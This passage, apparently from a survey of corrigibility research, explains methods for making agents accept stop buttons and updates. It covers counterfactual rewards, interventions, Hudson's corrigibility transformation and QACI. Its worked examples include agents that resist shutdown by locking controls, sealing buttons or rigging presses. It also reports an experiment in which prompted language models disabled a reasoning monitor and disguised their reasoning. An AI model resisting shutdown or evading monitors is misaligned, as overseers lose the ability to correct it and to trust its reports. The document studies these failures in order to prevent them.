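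### Acting as if an event were impossible

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief" and prove a general result about it (Theorem 13). Let Z be an unriggable event, such as "no miracle occurs", R the agent's reward, and c any constant. An agent with accurate beliefs that receives c if Z happens and R otherwise will act exactly like an agent that pursues R and treats Z as impossible.

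To prove it, start with the agent that treats Z as impossible. It multiplies the probability of each complete history h′ by 1 − I_Z(h′) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After a partial history h, it values policy π at

D(π) = [sum of P(h′ | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h′)) × R(h′)] / (1 − I_Z(h)).

The denominator is the probability that Z does not happen. It is the same for every policy, because Z is unriggable.

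The agent with accurate beliefs has the reward c × I_Z + (1 − I_Z) × R. Its average under policy π is

c × I_Z(h) + [sum of P(h′ | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h′)) × R(h′)] = c × I_Z(h) + (1 − I_Z(h)) × D(π).

Neither I_Z(h) nor c depends on the policy, so the second agent's value is the first agent's value times a constant, plus another constant. As long as 1 − I_Z(h) is positive, both agents rank all policies in the same order.

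For example, suppose a coin that the agent can't influence has a 0.999 chance of landing heads, and Z is the event that it lands heads. A bold plan earns 10 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, while a cautious plan earns 9 either way.

| Agent | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, ordinary reward | −998.99 | 9 |
| Treats heads as impossible | 10 | 9 |
| Accurate beliefs, reward fixed at 0 on heads | 0.01 | 0.009 |
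| Accurate beliefs, reward fixed at 500 on heads | 499.51 | 499.509 |

The last three agents all choose the bold plan. Fixing the reward shrinks the difference between the plans to a thousandth of its size but never reverses it.

The proof fails if the agent can influence whether Z happens. Suppose Z is a press of the stop button, and the agent can either do ordinary work or buy the lottery ticket with its device. An agent that treats a press as impossible scores work at 10 and the ticket at 1,000, so it buys the ticket. An agent that receives 0 after a press scores work at 9 and the ticket at 0.001, so it works, but it has a reason to prevent the press. If it received 20 after a press instead, it would have a reason to cause one.

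The theorem also requires Z to remain uncertain. If the record shows that Z has definitely happened, the disbelieving agent has to divide by zero, while the agent with the fixed reward receives c whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action over another. Armstrong's wire avoids this because the gas could have written any code, including the one that the operators sent, so no code that arrives can prove that there was no miracle.

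Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to their concert robot, which here earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing a wristband. Half the guests are adults, and appearance correctly indicates a guest's age two thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of guests, corrects any wristband mistakes and penalises the robot by 1 for each. Without the method, the robot gives everyone a wristband and earns an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance.

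The designer can fix this by counting rewards only when a human checks the guest. The robot then acts as if a check were certain. Since the check would correct a wrong wristband, giving one out no longer leads to an extra drink sale and only risks a penalty. The robot's best policy is therefore to give wristbands to the guests who look like adults. It still makes mistakes about the 99% of guests who aren't checked, but no longer deliberately.

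Some learning algorithms work as if interruptions will not happen, although nobody designed them to. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of a situation on the assumption that it will act optimally from then on. If somebody interrupts the agent, the estimate still assumes that it could have carried on. The Arbital entry contrasts this with Sarsa, which learns from what the agent actually did next. A Sarsa agent may learn that interruptions tend to follow certain situations, and start to avoid those situations.

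### The losing bet

Fallenstein accepts that Armstrong's random event defeats the lottery device if the agent cannot influence the event. The remaining objection is that the agent acts on false odds and somebody can take its money. Soares and colleagues briefly make the same point, saying that Armstrong's version leads agents to take bad gambles.

In the earlier button example, the link fails with probability 10^−100. When the agent evaluates a plan that includes a press, it uses the average of u given that the link fails. In effect, it moves all the probability from "press, link works" to "press, link fails", so if a press is certain, the agent plans as if the link were certain to fail.

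Suppose the agent has assets of 100, a businessperson has 1,000, and u counts the agent's assets. The bet goes as follows:

1. The agent promises to make sure that somebody presses its button.
2. It offers to pay the businessperson 100 if the link works, in return for 1,000 if the link fails.
3. The businessperson expects to gain almost exactly 100, because the chance of having to pay is 10^−100, and accepts.
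4. The agent scores the bet at 1,100, its assets if the link fails. Keeping its money scores 100, so it bets.
5. The link works, and the agent loses everything and shuts down.

The correction hides the loss. After the press, the agent receives v minus the average of v, plus 1,100, so its corrected utility is what it would have been if it had won.

If no one pressed the button, the agent would use the true odds and refuse the bet. The chance to bet therefore gives it a motive to press its own button, which it did not have under the original goal. Thorstad's exception for looming catastrophes does not apply, because this agent faces only an ordinary day's work.

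The bet differs from those philosophers use to show that someone's beliefs are incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem behind those bets: if the odds at which someone will bet break the laws of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss to one side. Once a press is certain, the agent's working odds give probability 1 to the link failing and 0 to its working. These odds are wildly wrong, but they break no law of probability. The agent's loss is not guaranteed either, since it would win 1,000 if the link did fail.

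### Whether the false odds are a defect

One reply is that the method is meant to produce the false odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent which disbelieves in heads will bet against heads "at any odds", and that an agent whose reward is fixed if the coin lands heads will do the same, because losing the bet makes no difference to it. A designer who fixes the reward has decided that nothing the agent does matters if the coin lands heads. This does little damage in the case of the concert robot, because the robot has no money to stake and the designer wants it to behave at every door as if someone were watching.

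The factory's designer never made such a declaration. The original goal is a safe shutdown after a press, and most owners would also want the company to still have its money afterwards. Adding a penalty for bankruptcy to v does not help, because the correction would cancel it. The repaired goal differs from the original in a case where the original was clear.

Forbidding the agent to gamble would not be enough, because ordinary business decisions can carry the same bet. Suppose the manager has announced that the button press will come at noon, and a customer offers a good price for goods delivered by evening, with a ruinous penalty for late delivery. An agent that plans as if the link will fail expects to keep the line running all afternoon, so it signs the contract. No gambler is involved, and the agent has not caused the press. Carey and Everitt (2023) also note, in *Human Control*, that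 the corrected agent neglects shutdown equipment. This fits the same pattern, since money spent on that equipment is wasted if the shutdown never takes effect.

Making the link less reliable does not correct the agent's overconfidence. If the button is certain to be pressed, the agent plans for a failed link whether the link fails once in 10^100 times or once in five. A higher failure rate does make other people more careful. The businessperson would refuse to risk 1,000 to win 100 if the link failed more than one time in eleven. But the agent would then ask for a smaller prize, since it sees any prize as pure profit. A failure rate that high would also make the manager's stop button unreliable.

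In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) makes a related criticism of a recent proposal by Thornley, in which the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it gains nothing by making sacrifices to stay on longer. Hudson argues that this treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, even when it is very unlikely.

Hudson's own method does without the rare event. The agent gets a free option to refuse any change to its goal, including a shutdown. Each action then earns the value that the original goal would expect from it if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent actually accepts:

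reward for acting and accepting = value of acting and refusing + bonus.

The agent would lose nothing by refusing a request, so it gains nothing by using resources to block one, and the bonus makes it accept. Hudson tests the idea in small grid worlds, where an agent on its way to a target passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. With the transformed goal, the agent should go straight to the target, without a detour to disable the requests, and accept a request if one comes.

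This agent would still sign the delivery contract, because its reward for signing is what signing would be worth if it refused to stop at noon. It would then accept the shutdown and owe the penalty. This does not contradict Hudson's theorem that the transformation does not reduce performance, because the theorem compares the two goals only up to the first request for a change.

### How small the chance can be

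If the event is very rare, the agent's doubts about its own model become another source of error. Suppose that under the agent's physical model, the link has a 10^−100 chance of failing at random, but the agent also assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has secretly cut the wire. If the link fails, sabotage is almost certainly the cause, so when the agent plans for a failed link, it plans for a situation with a saboteur. This is the earlier problem of the broken wire and the fire, except that both explanations now have positive probability, so the average is defined. However, an explanation that the designer never considered determines its value.

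In the comments on Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses on which the world is not what it seems. He concludes that there is a lower limit on how unlikely the event can safely be. If all the other explanations of a failed link have a combined probability of one in a billion, the limit looks like this:

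| Chance that the link fails at random | Share of failures with another cause |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About 0.1% |
| One in a billion | About half |
| 10^−100 | All but about 10^−91 |

The one-in-a-billion figure is an illustration, and nobody knows the right number for a real agent. *Pascal's Muggle*, an essay on tiny probabilities and enormous stakes, gives a sense of scale. Under some theories of rational belief, a hypothesis has a probability of about 2^−n if its shortest full description takes n binary digits. Since 2^−332 is roughly 10^−100, any rival explanation that takes fewer than 332 digits to describe, or about 41 characters of plain text, would outweigh the random failure. A short English sentence may need a much longer formal description, so a brief story about a saboteur isn't necessarily a serious rival. But a designer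 would have to exclude every rival whose formal description is shorter than 332 digits.

The thermodynamic miracle is even more vulnerable. After the code arrives, the agent plans for a miracle that happened to reproduce it, an event with probability m × 2^−100. If the definition of a miracle also covers a technician who deliberately overwrites the signal, even a remote chance of such a technician outweighs the chance that the gas did it. A technician may well have chosen to send the same code, so the agent might never have planned for the second AI to stay off.

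The designer could instead build an agent that assigns zero probability to sabotage and to errors in its model of physics. Christiano warns that forcing such confidence on an AI quickly has strange effects. Such an agent cannot recognise tampering even when it sees the cut wire.

He thinks it is better to avoid extremely unlikely conditions, partly for this reason and partly because the results would depend on how people behave when a nearly perfect device fails. He has no such objection to reasonably likely conditions. The concert's human check, which happens to one guest in a hundred, is common enough that the robot's doubts about its model should hardly matter. A stop button that failed once in a hundred presses would also fail often enough, but few factory managers would accept it.

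## Replacing the event with one the agent cannot influence

Humans check one in a hundred guests at the concert, and the robot cannot change that. Armstrong and O'Rourke also use this check as a substitute for the event that the robot's goal originally mentioned. They construct another substitute from what would have happened if the robot had behaved differently.

### Why the robot gives everyone a wristband

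The robot meets each guest twice. At the entrance it gives the guest a wristband, withholds one, or asks for identification. Asking for identification always reveals the guest's age, but the robot loses 1 for the inconvenience. At the bar it earns 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't.

A robot that does only one of the two jobs behaves sensibly. A guest who looks adult is a minor with probability 1/3, and a human catches the mistake with probability 1/100, so giving that guest a wristband has an expected penalty of 1/300. The expected penalty is 2/300 for withholding the wristband and 1 for asking for identification. A robot that works only at the entrance therefore decides by appearance, and one that works only at the bar serves the guests with wristbands.

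When the robot does both jobs, each wristband is also a future sale. Going by appearance puts wristbands on half the guests and earns

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

If everyone gets a wristband, a human catches one guest in 200. The robot loses 1 on that guest and earns 1 on each of the others, which comes to

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

Giving everyone a wristband also raises the share of minors who can buy alcohol from 33% to 99%.

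### What would have happened under a default policy

The policy counterfactual replaces an event X with a new event Y, "X would have happened if the agent had always followed the default policy π₀". At the concert, X is "the guest has a wristband" and π₀ is "always ask for identification". The default policy can be a poor one, because the robot never has to follow it. Always asking for identification, for example, would earn −1 per guest.

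To calculate the probability of Y after a history h, take each possible starting state s, find the chance of X from that state under π₀, and weight it by the probability that s was the real starting state:

I_Y(h) = sum over s of P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀).

In the expanded version of this formula, Armstrong and O'Rourke print π, the symbol for an ordinary policy, where they need π₀. With π₀, the event is unriggable. The robot can choose actions that teach it more about the guest's age, but it cannot choose actions that it expects to shift its beliefs about the age in a particular direction.

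A check gives a wristband to every adult and to no minor, so I_Y(h) is the robot's probability q that the guest is an adult. A drink is now worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is 1/3 for a guest who looks adult and −1/3 for one who looks like a minor. Handing out extra wristbands no longer creates sales but still brings penalties, so the robot goes by appearance again. This yields 50/300 per guest, compared with 49/300 for giving everyone a wristband.

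### When the substitute differs from the original

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that Y is not X, which matters at the concert because the two events often disagree there. The robot misjudges a third of the guests and the human corrects one in a hundred of those mistakes, so for 33% of guests, the decision to give or withhold a wristband is the opposite of what a check would have led to.

In this case the designer wanted Y, because the law concerns the guest's age and the wristband was only a sign of it. The original reward gave the robot 1 for serving a drink to a minor who wore a wristband, and the substitute corrects that error.

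Suppose a manager cuts the wristband off an adult guest who has drunk too much. The guest would still have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification, so Y remains true and the robot keeps serving. The designer wanted X here, because the manager was using the wristband to give an order. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method does not suit cases where people need actual control over the agent.

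The factory's stop button is such a case, and the agent's behaviour after a press depends on a seemingly harmless modelling choice. Suppose the default policy is to start promptly, which gives a 0.1 chance of a press, and that stopping the line at noon leaves 50 goods.

- If the model treats the manager's decision as a chance event at noon, the starting state contains no information about it, and I_Y stays at 0.1 even after a real press. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and a safe shutdown is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51, so the agent ignores the button.
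- If the model treats the manager as having decided at dawn, the decision is part of the starting state. A press reveals it, I_Y rises to 1, and the agent shuts down.

The two models predict the same observations. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that Y depends on the model and that equivalent models would also work, in the sense that each gives an unriggable event. But for a stop button, only the second model gives the event the designer needs.

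The choice of default matters as much. If π₀ were "give everyone a wristband", nearly every guest would count as entitled to a drink, and the robot would serve them all.

### Using the human check as the event

The causal counterfactual is meant to leave people in control. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and two rewards, R₁ for when X happens and R₀ for when it doesn't. The agent receives

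I_Y₁ × R₁ + I_Y₀ × R₀.

The probability of Y₁ must never exceed the lowest probability that X has under any policy, and the probability of Y₀ must never exceed the lowest probability that "not X" has under any policy. At least one of Y₁ and Y₀ must remain possible after every history, and each must be statistically independent of its reward.

Suppose that X is now certain whatever the agent does. The chance of "not X" is zero, so the chance of Y₀ is zero too, and only the first term remains. Since the agent cannot change the probability of Y₁, it maximises R₁. If X is certain not to happen, the agent maximises R₀ by the same argument.

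At the concert, the two events are "a human checked this guest, who is an adult" and "a human checked this guest, who is a minor". Serving a drink has utility 1 in the first case, −1 in the second, and 0 if no human checked the guest. A guest who still has a wristband cannot be a minor whom a human checked. If that guest looked adult at the entrance, a drink is worth 2/299, the chance that a human made a check and found nothing wrong. A drink for a guest who looked young and has no wristband is worth −2/299. The robot therefore serves exactly the guests with wristbands.

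At the entrance, extra wristbands bring nothing, because a human check would remove the wrong ones.

| Reward for drinks depends on | Wristbands by appearance | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a wristband | 0.497 | 0.99 |
| Whether a check would have given one | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| The result of a human check | 0.0017 | 0 |

The paper's proof assumes that being an adult whom a human checked is independent of getting a drink. This is false under the proof's recommended policy, because every such adult can get a drink but only half of all guests can. Calculating the scores directly, as in the table, gives the same conclusion without the assumption.

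The method works only if the robot cannot tell which guests the human checked. If the human stamped the hands of the checked guests, a drink for anyone without a stamp would be worth nothing either way, and the robot would have no reason to follow the wristbands when serving those without stamps.

The conditions are also hard to meet for a stop button. If the lock makes a press impossible, the lowest chance of a press is zero, so Y₁ must have probability zero from the start. After a prompt start and a real press, Y₀ is also impossible, and the reward is zero whatever the agent does. A causal counterfactual therefore exists only if both a press and its absence are strongly attainable. The concert meets this condition because the human can always add or remove a wristband.

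The factory's designer could address this problem with a hidden device that forces a press on one random day in a hundred, even past the lock, and blocks every press on another random day in a hundred. Each morning the agent would plan as if the device were about to either force a press or block every press, with equal odds. It would start promptly, and it would also maintain the machines' stopping gear, which Armstrong's correction gave it no reason to do. But it would still treat a press as an even chance when the real chance was about one in ten.

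### Interventions

Both substitutes are events that the agent can have beliefs about. An intervention instead changes the agent's causal model by setting the button to "unpressed" directly and leaving every other rule unchanged.

Conditioning on "no press" means dividing by its probability, but intervening does not. Let w stand for everything that affects output and does not depend on the button, such as the wire, the building and the morning's work. Then

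P(output | do(no press)) = sum over w of P(w) × P(output | w, no press).

The last factor is a rule in the model that gives the line's output for given inputs, so the agent can look it up even when a press is certain. On the day with the timer, this gives 10 batches, whereas conditioning could give anything from 0 to 10.

An agent that has learned its model only from days when the button was pressed may predict poorly what happens when it is not pressed. The designer also has to choose which variable the intervention sets. If it sets the button but not the manager's wishes, the manager still wants the line stopped and may switch off the power, which brings output back to zero.

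### Ignoring effects through one channel

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the AI researchers Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah use interventions to express a goal of the form "maximise this, but ignore whatever the action does through that". They call the agent's action A, the channel B and the outcome C. In their first example, an agent should earn as much reward as possible without gaining anything by rewriting the program that issues the reward.

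Let d be the agent's actual way of choosing actions, which may involve chance, and let d′ be an alternative. The score of d′ takes four steps:

1. Draw an action A from d.
2. Find the state of the channel B that follows from A.
3. Draw an action A′ from d′.
4. Find the outcome C of A′ with B held at the value from step 2, and record its utility.

The average result is v_d(d′). The agent's choice d is optimal if v_d(d′) ≤ v_d(d) for every alternative d′. The agent is then doing as well as it can while treating the button's behaviour as fixed, even though its own choice produced that behaviour. Such a d always exists if the agent may randomise.

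A shutdown game illustrates the rule. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and a measure of orderly shutdown if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button really pressed? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 |
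| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button held at "unpressed" the agent would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten, people press the button, and it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to take each action with probability 1/2. The button is then pressed with probability 1/2, and both actions score 5.

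As the designer hoped, the agent never presses or destroys the button. But its real utility is always zero. On some days it shuts down without being asked and makes nothing, and on the others it carries on until people stop it. The score of 5 comes from pairing each action with a button state that the other action produced.

In a longer version of the game, the agent has ten steps and can see and react to the button, which people press after the eighth paperclip. Taylor and Olah first suggest stopping after seven or eight paperclips with equal probability. A reader points out that the agent would score better by making eight and continuing if nobody has pressed the button. The corrected solution is to shut down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise work until the press. The agent scores this at 50/9 (about 5.6) but actually gets 10/9 (about 1.1).

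*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes making the channel artificially independent of the action. This version must assume a distribution over actions to calculate the channel's probabilities, whereas Taylor and Olah take the distribution from the agent's own behaviour.

### The coin, the staple and the paperclip

A comment on the post describes a case where the agent cannot influence whether the button is pressed. Somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and makes either a staple or a paperclip. Somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it isn't, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The designer plainly wants paperclips after heads and staples after tails.

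The agent scores a policy by drawing the button from one run of the world and the product from another. Each run has its own coin toss, so the toss that the agent sees tells it nothing about the button in the calculation. The score of a policy is

½ × (α × chance of a paperclip + β × chance of a staple).

With α = 3 and β = 2, the four simple policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Real average utility | Agent's score |
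|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent always makes paperclips, and it cannot tell the best policy from the worst. If α and β were equal, it would be indifferent between all four policies.

Another commenter replies that this is what the designer asked for, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button, which the agent is supposed to ignore. A critic could answer that the original goal contains no such request, because the agent was meant to ignore only its own effect on the button, and it does not cause the coin toss.

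The original commenter similarly argues that people may reach for the button several steps before they press it, and that a well-designed agent would notice this and begin a safe shutdown without trying to influence whether they press it.

The commenter recalls that Taylor knew of a version that does respond to such signs but is not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would want to change its own decision rule. The table suggests how this could happen. An agent that drew the button's state only after seeing the coin would match its product to the coin. But before the toss, it would score that plan at 1.25 and committing to paperclips at 1.5, so it would prefer to commit.

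### Setting what people want

The online essay *Stop button* applies the intervention one step earlier, to people's wish to press. Let V be the agent's ordinary utility, and let B measure whether somebody presses the button and the agent then shuts down. The agent maximises

B_s + V_f,

where B_s is the value of B if a human tries to press the button and V_f is the value of V if no human tries. The agent works out both terms by running its model of the world with the human's wish held at one value and then at the other.

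Suppose a working stop in the factory is worth 60. A prompt start is then worth 60 + 100 = 160. Locking the control room is worth 0 + 98 = 98, with 0 for the stop because a manager who wanted to press the button could not. The lottery device also fails, because it presses the button unless the ticket wins, and V_f includes the output lost on every day the ticket loses. V_f has a value even if the manager is certain to press.

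The essay lists several side effects:

- The agent has a reason to watch people closely for any wish to press, and to press for them in case they trip on the way.
- It has a reason to keep people alive so that they can press, possibly in conditions worse than death.
- The prospect of being stopped gives it no reason to please anyone, because it treats people's wishes as fixed.
- It has no reason to connect its helpers to the button. In one of the essay's scenarios, an agent shuts down on request while its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms of its utility are still high.

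The formula also requires the agent's model to have a separate variable for "a human wants to press the button", which a model the agent has learned for itself may lack. The author suggests building two linked models, one of physics and one of people, and intervening by replacing the model of people. The people in the replacement model would have to act like real people, or the agent might learn to respond only to strange ways of reaching for a button.

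In an exchange below the essay, a critic raises a related objection. The author wants to train the agent in simulations where something outside the agent's control always fixes people's wishes, but nothing does this in the real world. There, people become alarmed because of what the agent has done, so the variable on which its utility depends seems to be missing. The critic imagines an agent that seals off its button when people panic, reasoning that they want to stop it for ordinary reasons and not because of an intervention.

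The author answers that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. In some of the simulations, people will have good reason to be alarmed, and their wish to press the button will also be fixed. An agent that seals off the button will score badly in those simulations. This deals with the problem of the sealed button as long as the agent behaves in the world as it did in training.

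The critic doubts that it would, because an intelligent agent would notice that people in the simulations react normally to everything except its bad conduct, and would also notice when people started reacting to that too. The author replies that a neural network could learn the exception, and that the agent would spend little time in unfamiliar conditions because it would shut down soon after people tried to stop it, but admits to having underestimated the problem. The argument about timing covers only the period after people try to stop the agent, whereas an agent in use meets people who react to its conduct from the first day.

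The two end closer to agreement than they began. The critic restates the proposal as an agent that is certain its actions don't affect whether people want to stop it, and grants that such an agent sees no benefit in manipulating what they want. But the belief is false, and the critic points out that anyone could take the agent's money by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it acts frighteningly. Fallenstein objected to Armstrong's random event on the grounds that the agent accepts the same kind of bet.

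### A free option to refuse

In Hudson's corrigibility transformation, the unrealised case is the agent refusing an update, which it is free to do, rather than something in other people's minds. The transformation rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent refused updates from an approved channel, plus a bonus if the agent accepts them. It also makes the agent maximise only its next reward, which already includes the action's long-run value under the original goal.

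The agent receives this reward after choosing an action but before taking it, so it cannot raise the reward by tampering with its goal while acting.

In Hudson's grid world, suppose the target is worth 32 and loses 5% of its value with each move, and a shutdown request arrives on the way with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the direct route takes 10 moves and a detour to disable the requests takes 14. With a bonus of 8, the values are as follows.

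| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designer simply forbids refusal, the agent takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts. The argument holds only if the detour has some drawback for the agent, and Hudson warns that an action that blocked updates without any drawback would carry no penalty.

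The agent can always refuse, so the calculation never involves an event it can't bring about. But an agent that always accepts stops learning what happens when it refuses. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing have the same results, so the agent can learn about refusing by accepting. For cases where a request does arrive, Hudson suggests that the choice to accept should sometimes fail to take effect during training.

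### Hudson's experiments

The first experiment is a larger version of the example, with two tiles that each shut the agent down with probability 0.9. One is an approved channel and the other is not, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the approved one. Hudson trained each of five designs 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the runs that ended in an accepted shutdown were:

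| Design | Accepted shutdowns, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 57 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 6 |
| Small reward for shutting down | 4 |
| Standard training | 4 |
| No option to refuse | 0 |

Since requests arrive only 90% of the time, 57 is about as many as possible. The agents that could not refuse disabled the approved tile in 40 of their 64 runs. When neither tile was active, the transformed agents reached the target every time, so the transformation did not make them worse at the task.

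In the second experiment, an agent earns 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes it pick only ripe ones. Hudson trained each design 32 times and tested it on 1,024 random maps. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted an update on about 98% of maps, compared with about 5% for agents with standard training. Agents that could not refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per map, while agents with standard training picked 7.8. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation on these maps, but where fruit was scarce it led to updates on only 74% of maps, compared with 95% for the transformation.

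The third experiment uses three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave each of them 64 programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass, and told them to cheat. He warned them in the prompt that their code would not run if a fourth model, which monitored their reasoning, detected the cheating. The models could run a command to switch off this monitor. When their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, they ran it in 73% of cases. When the goal was transformed so that they were to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, they disabled it in 1% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

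The fall from 73% to 1% is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt included an instruction not to use the command. The fall in disguised reasoning is stronger evidence, since the prompt had no instruction against it. But Kimi-K2.5 accounted for nearly all of that reasoning, and part of the change could be because the new prompt also dropped the instruction to avoid getting caught. Hudson did not test a prompt that kept that instruction and only added "do not disable the monitor".

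## Goals defined by what people would have said

The factory's owner is travelling, and the designer wants the agent to make whatever the owner would say to make if somebody asked her. The designer can set a variable in a causal model to "asked", but also has to specify which version of the owner hears the question, how long she thinks about it, and how to turn her answer into a utility function that the agent can maximise.

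### A mathematical model of a person

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a way of arriving at a goal instead of the goal itself. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned the idea into a precise definition. He does not think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge, nobody had previously given a precise goal that an agent could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible results.

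*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay, summarises the scheme. The designers make a mathematical model of one person's brain and describe an environment in which the model would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The agent's utility function, U, is the one the model would eventually settle on.

If the person is the factory's owner, the designers keep her brain as they recorded it and the rules of the simulated environment as they wrote them, but replace her surroundings and the rest of her life. Nobody has to run the model. The essay compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

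The agent has to guess the output of a mathematical function. It never conditions on the event that the owner reflects for centuries, so it never divides by that event's probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 chance that U counts umbrellas and a 0.3 chance that U counts coats, and the factory can make 100 of either. Making umbrellas then has an expected utility of 70, and making coats has an expected utility of 30. If reading the owner's letters would settle the question but use up the time needed to make 10 goods, reading them first would have an expected utility of 90. The agent might also telephone her, since the living owner's opinion is evidence about what the model would conclude. The designers still need a rule for a model that never finishes or that outputs nonsense.

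The agent can't bribe or frighten the model, because the function has the same output whatever happens in the factory, but it may affect the output indirectly. Suppose the simulated environment contains a powerful computer, and the model uses it to test how the agent would behave under several utility functions. The model's conclusion then depends on the agent's program. An agent that understands this has a reason to behave during the test in whatever way gets it an easy goal. The designers can leave the agent out of the environment, but a model with a good computer and centuries to work could write a copy of it.

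The blog essay objects that every modelling decision is also a decision about values. Hungry people tend to be less charitable, so the designers might leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others. The designers must also choose whose brain to use and how long to let it think. These choices would matter little if nearly every careful thinker ended up with the same utility function, but the essay considers this too uncertain to rely on when the future is at stake. Running two versions of the process and comparing the results would test it, but nobody can run the process, which is why the scheme exists.

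### Swapping a file

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, uses the owner herself instead of a model of her brain. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define it entirely in mathematics. With the factory's owner in the role of the person who answers, it works as follows:

1. The owner's laptop holds a file, *q*. The designers also save two large collections of data, one from before *q* existed and one from afterwards. These help to pick out the real world from all the worlds that a computer could simulate.
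2. A program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ.
3. A partner program joins τ to a different file of the same length, *q′*. This file contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", followed by padding.
4. The altered world runs forward under its usual laws. The owner finds *q′*, thinks about it and saves an answer.
5. The definition takes as her answer a later file that carries the right signature, a long string of digits that somebody can compute only with a lot of work from the answer and *q′*.
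6. The answer is a piece of mathematics. Evaluating it gives each of the agent's possible actions a score between 0 and 1, and the agent looks for an action with a high expected score.

The real file stays where it is, and nobody in the real world sees *q′*. At the moment of the swap, everything outside the file is the same in both worlds, though the worlds may differ more after that. Like an intervention on a button, the swap does not require a probability for the event that the file contained a question.

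Many pairs of programs could do the splitting and joining, so the definition gives more weight to short, fast ones and requires each pair to work for every possible replacement file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a simpler online post about the idea, says that a way of extracting a file from one world will produce garbage in the great majority of others. The hope is that it will work often enough for the real answers to outweigh the garbage.

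The amount of noise the scheme can tolerate depends on the scores. Suppose the owner's answer has three quarters of the weight and scores umbrellas at 0.9 and coats at 0.4, while a stray file has the rest and scores umbrellas at 0 and coats at 1. Umbrellas average 0.675 and coats 0.55, so the agent makes umbrellas. If the stray file had more than a third of the weight, the agent would make coats. The signature is meant to keep the stray file's weight small. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a form of bargaining between scoring functions in which threats have less power.

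QACI's result assigns numbers to actions rather than histories, so it isn't a utility function in the usual sense. Leake and Persson could have asked the owner for one over histories, but they see no benefit in it. Her answer therefore has to cover forecasting as well as values. She has to work out what making umbrellas would lead to, or find a formula that does.

A week may be too short for that, but her answer can contain a formula for putting more questions to her. At the end of the week, she can write down her notes and an instruction to give them to her as a new *q′*. The next round starts with her on the same morning, but with a different file. A thousand rounds would give her a thousand weeks of thought without her ever aging more than a week.

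The swap also means that nothing in the altered world explains the file's contents. Suppose *q* consists of random digits and the owner knows about the scheme. If she opens the file and finds an English sentence, she can infer that she is in the altered world. She may then write a careful answer, or spend the week wondering what will happen to her on Friday.

### An answer that nobody reads

Nobody will ever see the owner answer a swapped file, so nobody can check a guess about what she would write. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, instead base a goal on a hypothetical case that sometimes happens. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It may still gain influence through its answers, and they assume the worst case, in which at least one answer would persuade people to release it.

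Even a forecast that seems harmless can change what it predicts. Suppose the owner asks how many umbrellas the factory will sell next month. If nobody reads the forecast, sales will be 80 or 120 with equal probability, an average of 100. If people do read it, shops order more of whatever the oracle expects to sell, and average sales become 70 plus 60% of the forecast. An oracle rewarded for matching actual sales after people read its forecast will forecast 175, because 70 + 0.6 × 175 = 175.

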